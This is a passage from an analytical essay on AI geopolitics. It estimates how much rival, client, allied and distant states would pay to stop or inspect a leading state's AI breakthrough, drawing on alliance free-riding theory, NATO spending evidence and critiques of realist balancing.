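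The client is the most exposed of the four, but it would pay only a twentieth as much as the rival because its economy is a fortieth the size. Its $20 billion would still be the greater sacrifice, at 4% of GDP compared with 2% for the rival. Exposure alone is therefore a guide to how alarmed a government should be, but estimating who might pay for a large project requires multiplying exposure by GDP.

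If stopping the breakthrough cost $100 billion, only the rival would pay for it alone. The client and the ally together would pay at most $32 billion, so they would not stop it without the rival. If it cost $410 billion, no state would pay for it alone, but the rival, the client and the ally could cover it together if each paid nearly its maximum. Stopping the breakthrough would leave the buyer $8 billion worse off even if it paid nothing, so it would have reason to spend up to that amount protecting the leader's project.

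The cost of sabotage has to include retaliation. If sabotage carried a 1% chance of a war that cost the rival half a year's GDP, that risk alone would add $100 billion to the expected cost. A rival willing to pay $400 billion might therefore still decide against sabotage and spend the money on catching up.

### How shared harm can change a state's side

If C rises from 5 to 10 for every state, the buyer's exposure goes from −2% to 3%, turning positive when C passes 7. At 10, the buyer would pay up to $12 billion to stop a breakthrough it previously wanted. The rival, which already opposed the breakthrough, would pay up to $500 billion instead of $400 billion. A stronger belief in shared harm matters most for states with little else to fear from the leader.

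A similar reversal can occur among the states that build the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the two are closely matched and think losing control would do little harm compared with the advantage of winning, both race. When they think it would do enough harm, each does better to pause. In between, they can face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and each may race because it distrusts the other.

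C could be so large that the other terms hardly matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to remove even a risk of about 1% that AI wipes out humanity. Consumption is about three quarters of world GDP, so ten years of such payments would come to about 75% of one year's GDP. With C at 75, the client's exposure would be 110% and the buyer's 68%. Relative to its economy, the buyer would then have more than half as much at stake as the client, and alliances would matter much less.

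Actual spending on AI safety is close to 0% of world GDP, according to the same paper. Governments may think the risk is far below 1%, or count only their own citizens, or expect someone else to pay.

The buyer's change of side also depends on how much of the shared harm stopping the leader would prevent. If C is 10 but another developer would cause half of that harm anyway, only 5 counts towards the value of stopping the leader, and the buyer's net figure returns to −2%. The buyer would then prefer a measure that covers every developer.

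### Paying for inspections instead

Inspections could reduce shared harm without preventing the breakthrough, and the four states would value them very differently from an embargo. Suppose inspections left the chance of a breakthrough at 50% but cut the shared harm from it by a fifth. Each state would pay up to 0.5 × 0.2 × C × GDP. With C at 5, that is $100 billion for the rival, $20 billion each for the ally and the buyer, and $2.5 billion for the client.

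Now all four states gain. The ally would pay more for inspections than for stopping the project, and the buyer would pay for inspections although it opposed an embargo. The client would pay much less, because inspections would do nothing about the neighbour it fears.

Inspections must still be cheap enough for countries to accept them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so each would pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. Lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of that and saved development costs for the other 0.6. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86, so both accept. At twice the price, it would cost about 1.72 and neither would accept.

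The required monitoring also grows over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project could then catch up faster, so inspectors would have to find it sooner. In the example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan's model has only two countries, and its values are illustrative. But if other states paid half the inspectors' bill, the effect on the two countries would be the same as halving the price. The buyer and the ally could therefore help keep a pause going, even though neither could stop a superpower's project.

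### Why one state may pay for the rest

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why large allies tend to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of common defence. Deterring a common enemy protects every member of an alliance, whoever pays for it. Each ally therefore buys more defence only while the extra is worth its price to that ally alone.

They illustrate this with two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a unit of defence costs 8. When the alliance has q units, one more is worth 20 − q to Big Atlantis and half that to Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 12 units and Little Atlantis 4. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys 12. Another unit would then be worth only 4 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none and still gets a third of the total benefit.

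The alliance also ends up with too little defence. A thirteenth unit would be worth about 12 to the two countries together and would cost 8, but neither will buy it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser propose splitting the cost of each extra unit in proportion to how much each country benefits from it. If Big Atlantis paid two thirds and Little Atlantis one third, both would want about 14.7 units.

In the AI example, the rival great power is in Big Atlantis's position. If stopping the breakthrough costs $100 billion, the rival will pay it all if necessary, so the client can choose to contribute nothing, even though it has twice as much at stake relative to its economy. Looking back on the article, Zeckhauser added that the biggest ally can press smaller ones to spend more, and that this is more likely to work when the sums are small. The client might therefore offer bases or a token payment.

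Olson and Zeckhauser call an ally "larger" if it places a higher total value on the alliance's defence. This can be because it is rich or because it has more to fear, and they mention that a state on the enemy's border may value defence more than one farther away. Exposure to a rival's AI breakthrough could replace proximity in that argument.

When exposure is unequal, some states may not want the good at all, a possibility the Atlantis example leaves out. Little Atlantis is happy for Big Atlantis to spend more, but the buyer would object if the rival spent more on stopping the leader. A state that contributes nothing may be free riding, or it may hope the effort fails. Outsiders may be unable to tell which until somebody asks the state to vote or to stop selling parts.

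The ally would gain $12 billion from stopping the breakthrough, but if it openly helped the leader's rival, it could lose the leader's protection, which might be worth far more. So it would probably lobby the leader for safeguards instead.

### How well the theory of free riding has held up

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, and the rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent was 0.49. However, allies pay more when some of the benefit is theirs alone. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, because it was also fighting to keep its African colonies.

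Later evidence is weaker. Runje and Kotarski recount that the link between economic size and defence spending faded after 1967, when NATO began to rely less on nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. A nuclear deterrent can protect many allies at once, but troops defending Norway can't also defend Turkey. *Free-riding in alliances*, a study of how smaller NATO members responded to American and Soviet spending from 1956 to 1988, found that most did free ride, but the smallest did so no more than the others. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's GDP free ride.

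Stopping an AI breakthrough may fit the original theory better than most of these alliances do. If the leader's project fails, every state that feared it is safer, and nobody can exclude the ones that didn't contribute. But past alliances give good reason not to assume that small states will contribute nothing. They may contribute if they get something of their own in return, such as weapons, a say in the rules or a place on the inspection team.

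### How far the estimate depends on its numbers

The terms are hard to measure. The share of a country's AI that comes from abroad, one possible measure of D, hardly differs between countries. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States or China, and almost every other state gets the most capable AI through foreign interfaces and cloud services. Countries do differ in vulnerability, but nobody can observe it before a cut-off.

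The terms also overlap. The client loses 10 because its protector is weaker and 20 because its neighbour is stronger, but these may be the same lost war counted twice. If only the 20 should count, the client's exposure is 30% and it would pay $15 billion. The ally can't keep all the gains from the leader's AI and also lose its access, so one has to weight G and D by how likely each outcome is. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a state could lose the best AI for its defence while attackers still had something nearly as good. That loss belongs partly to D and partly to R.

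One way to see whether these problems matter is to let every term be half or double its value in the table.

| State | Lowest | Original estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power | $200 billion | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| The rival's client | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Dependent ally of the leader | −$54 billion | $12 billion | $84 billion |
| Distant buyer | −$58 billion | −$8 billion | $38 billion |

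The rival would pay the most in every case, and is the only state that would spend $100 billion alone. The client always wants the breakthrough stopped. It is uncertain whether the ally and the buyer would gain or lose overall, because their large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Many real states probably resemble the ally or the buyer, so the estimate is least reliable for the states whose position is hardest to guess.

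### Perceived exposure and changing exposure

Roussel and colleagues note that governments act on the exposure they perceive, and argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters by experts, government actions and opinion polls. Letters and polls are only indirect evidence of what a cabinet believes. The leading state can try to influence these beliefs by promising access to its AI, while its rival has an interest in making the danger look worse.

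A state can also reduce its real exposure. Suppose the ally could cut D from 8 to 3 by building its own data centres and adapting open models. With a 50% chance of a breakthrough, that would save it $100 billion on average (0.5 × 5% × $4 trillion), while stopping the breakthrough is worth only $12 billion to it. The ally also keeps the whole benefit of its own data centres, so it has no reason to wait for other countries to pay.

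Once the ally had done this, its exposure would fall from 3% to −2%, and it would prefer the breakthrough to go ahead. Policies that make middle powers less dependent on the leader could therefore make them less willing to restrain it, unless they also worry about shared harm. An estimate of exposure could also go out of date within a few years.

### Whether the revised theory could be wrong

Critics of Walt have long complained that his theory can explain almost anything. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, object that Walt combines power and perceived intentions in a single idea of threat without setting their weights in advance, which they say rules out "virtually no potential cause of rational balancing". The theory fits western Europe's Cold War alliance with the United States, but if western Europe had sided with Moscow, a defender could have explained that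 too by saying that American power outweighed Soviet nearness and intentions.

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, criticized realism more broadly. Realism is Walt's school, which explains world politics mainly by power. Vasquez applied a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Scholars may revise a theory when evidence contradicts it, but the revisions should lead to new discoveries rather than only explain away the failure. Vasquez judged that realist research on balancing failed this test, partly because realists kept adding propositions and would not specify what evidence would make them abandon the theory.

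Realists have replied. In *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?* (Feaver, Hellman and colleagues), Peter Feaver argues that Legro and Moravcsik define realism too rigidly. The exposure estimate doesn't depend on which theories count as realist. The complaint about weights is more serious, because the estimate has five terms, one of them negative, and could be made to fit any behaviour. If Brazil resisted a Chinese breakthrough, one could say that its D must have been high, and if it did nothing, that its G must have been.

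The definition of balancing can cause the same trouble. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* finds that realists increasingly disagree about what counts as balancing. If any regulation, speech or subsidy for a local AI company counts, one can find balancing almost everywhere.

To avoid this, a researcher would have to publish a range for each term and each state before the event, and a list of the acts that count as resistance. They should also compare the results with forecasts based only on distance, only on GDP or only on intentions. If a simpler forecast were as accurate, the extra terms would not be worth including.

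### Predictions that could fail

Spending on substitutes offers a test of D before any breakthrough happens. Among states of similar wealth, those that a long cut-off would hurt most should spend the largest shares of GDP on their own computing power and models. This should hold even among close American allies. If spending followed only national income, or only dislike of the United States, D would add little to the explanation.

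A second prediction is that the leader's allies, and rich states with few enemies, should be more willing to fund verification inspections than to help stop a project. Proposals of this kind already exist for two American allies. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, though it would need support from the United States and China. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could provide verification for AI arms control.

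Neither proposal is a government commitment, and some of the money for such work is private. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million in grants for work on how middle powers can make AI safer, including by helping to verify agreements as neutral parties. The prediction could be tested if governments set up an inspection body. It would be wrong if most of the body's outside funding came from states like the client, which have a dangerous neighbour and a weakening protector, while Britain, Australia and similar states helped to block AI projects but would not pay for inspectors.

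If the rich allies paid nothing for either, free riding could be another explanation consistent with the theory, but it can be tested too. Olson and Zeckhauser found that smaller NATO members paid a larger share of their national income than big members did for shared pipelines and depots, where every member had agreed to cover a fixed percentage of each cost. An inspection body with agreed percentages should therefore get more from small states than one that relies on voluntary contributions. The percentages would have to be binding, since larger members of the United Nations met more of their assessed quotas in 1961 than smaller ones did.

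A serious accident with an escaped AI system would test how much shared harm matters to governments. States that had welcomed the leader's AI should change sides most often, because they had little other reason to object. They might vote for a binding limit they had previously opposed, or stop supplying a project that refused inspection. If only the leader's existing rivals called for restrictions a year after the accident, shared harm would matter much less than the estimate assumes.

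The hardest test of the estimate would come if a Chinese developer seemed close to a breakthrough and the United States asked other countries to join binding restrictions on supplies to that developer. The estimate predicts that Japan and South Korea would join, Brazil would mostly stay out, and Pakistan would refuse. Distance alone would give the wrong forecast for Pakistan, which borders China while Japan does not. But intentions alone would be enough to forecast both countries correctly, so these two cases can't show that the estimate's other terms are needed.

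South Korea and Chile make a better comparison, because both are American treaty allies but only South Korea has a dangerous neighbour. Even if China were equally friendly to both, South Korea should be willing to lose more trade, relative to its GDP, to keep China from getting so far ahead in AI. If Chile were willing to lose as much, then alliance position and regional conflict would not explain how much trade a state would give up.
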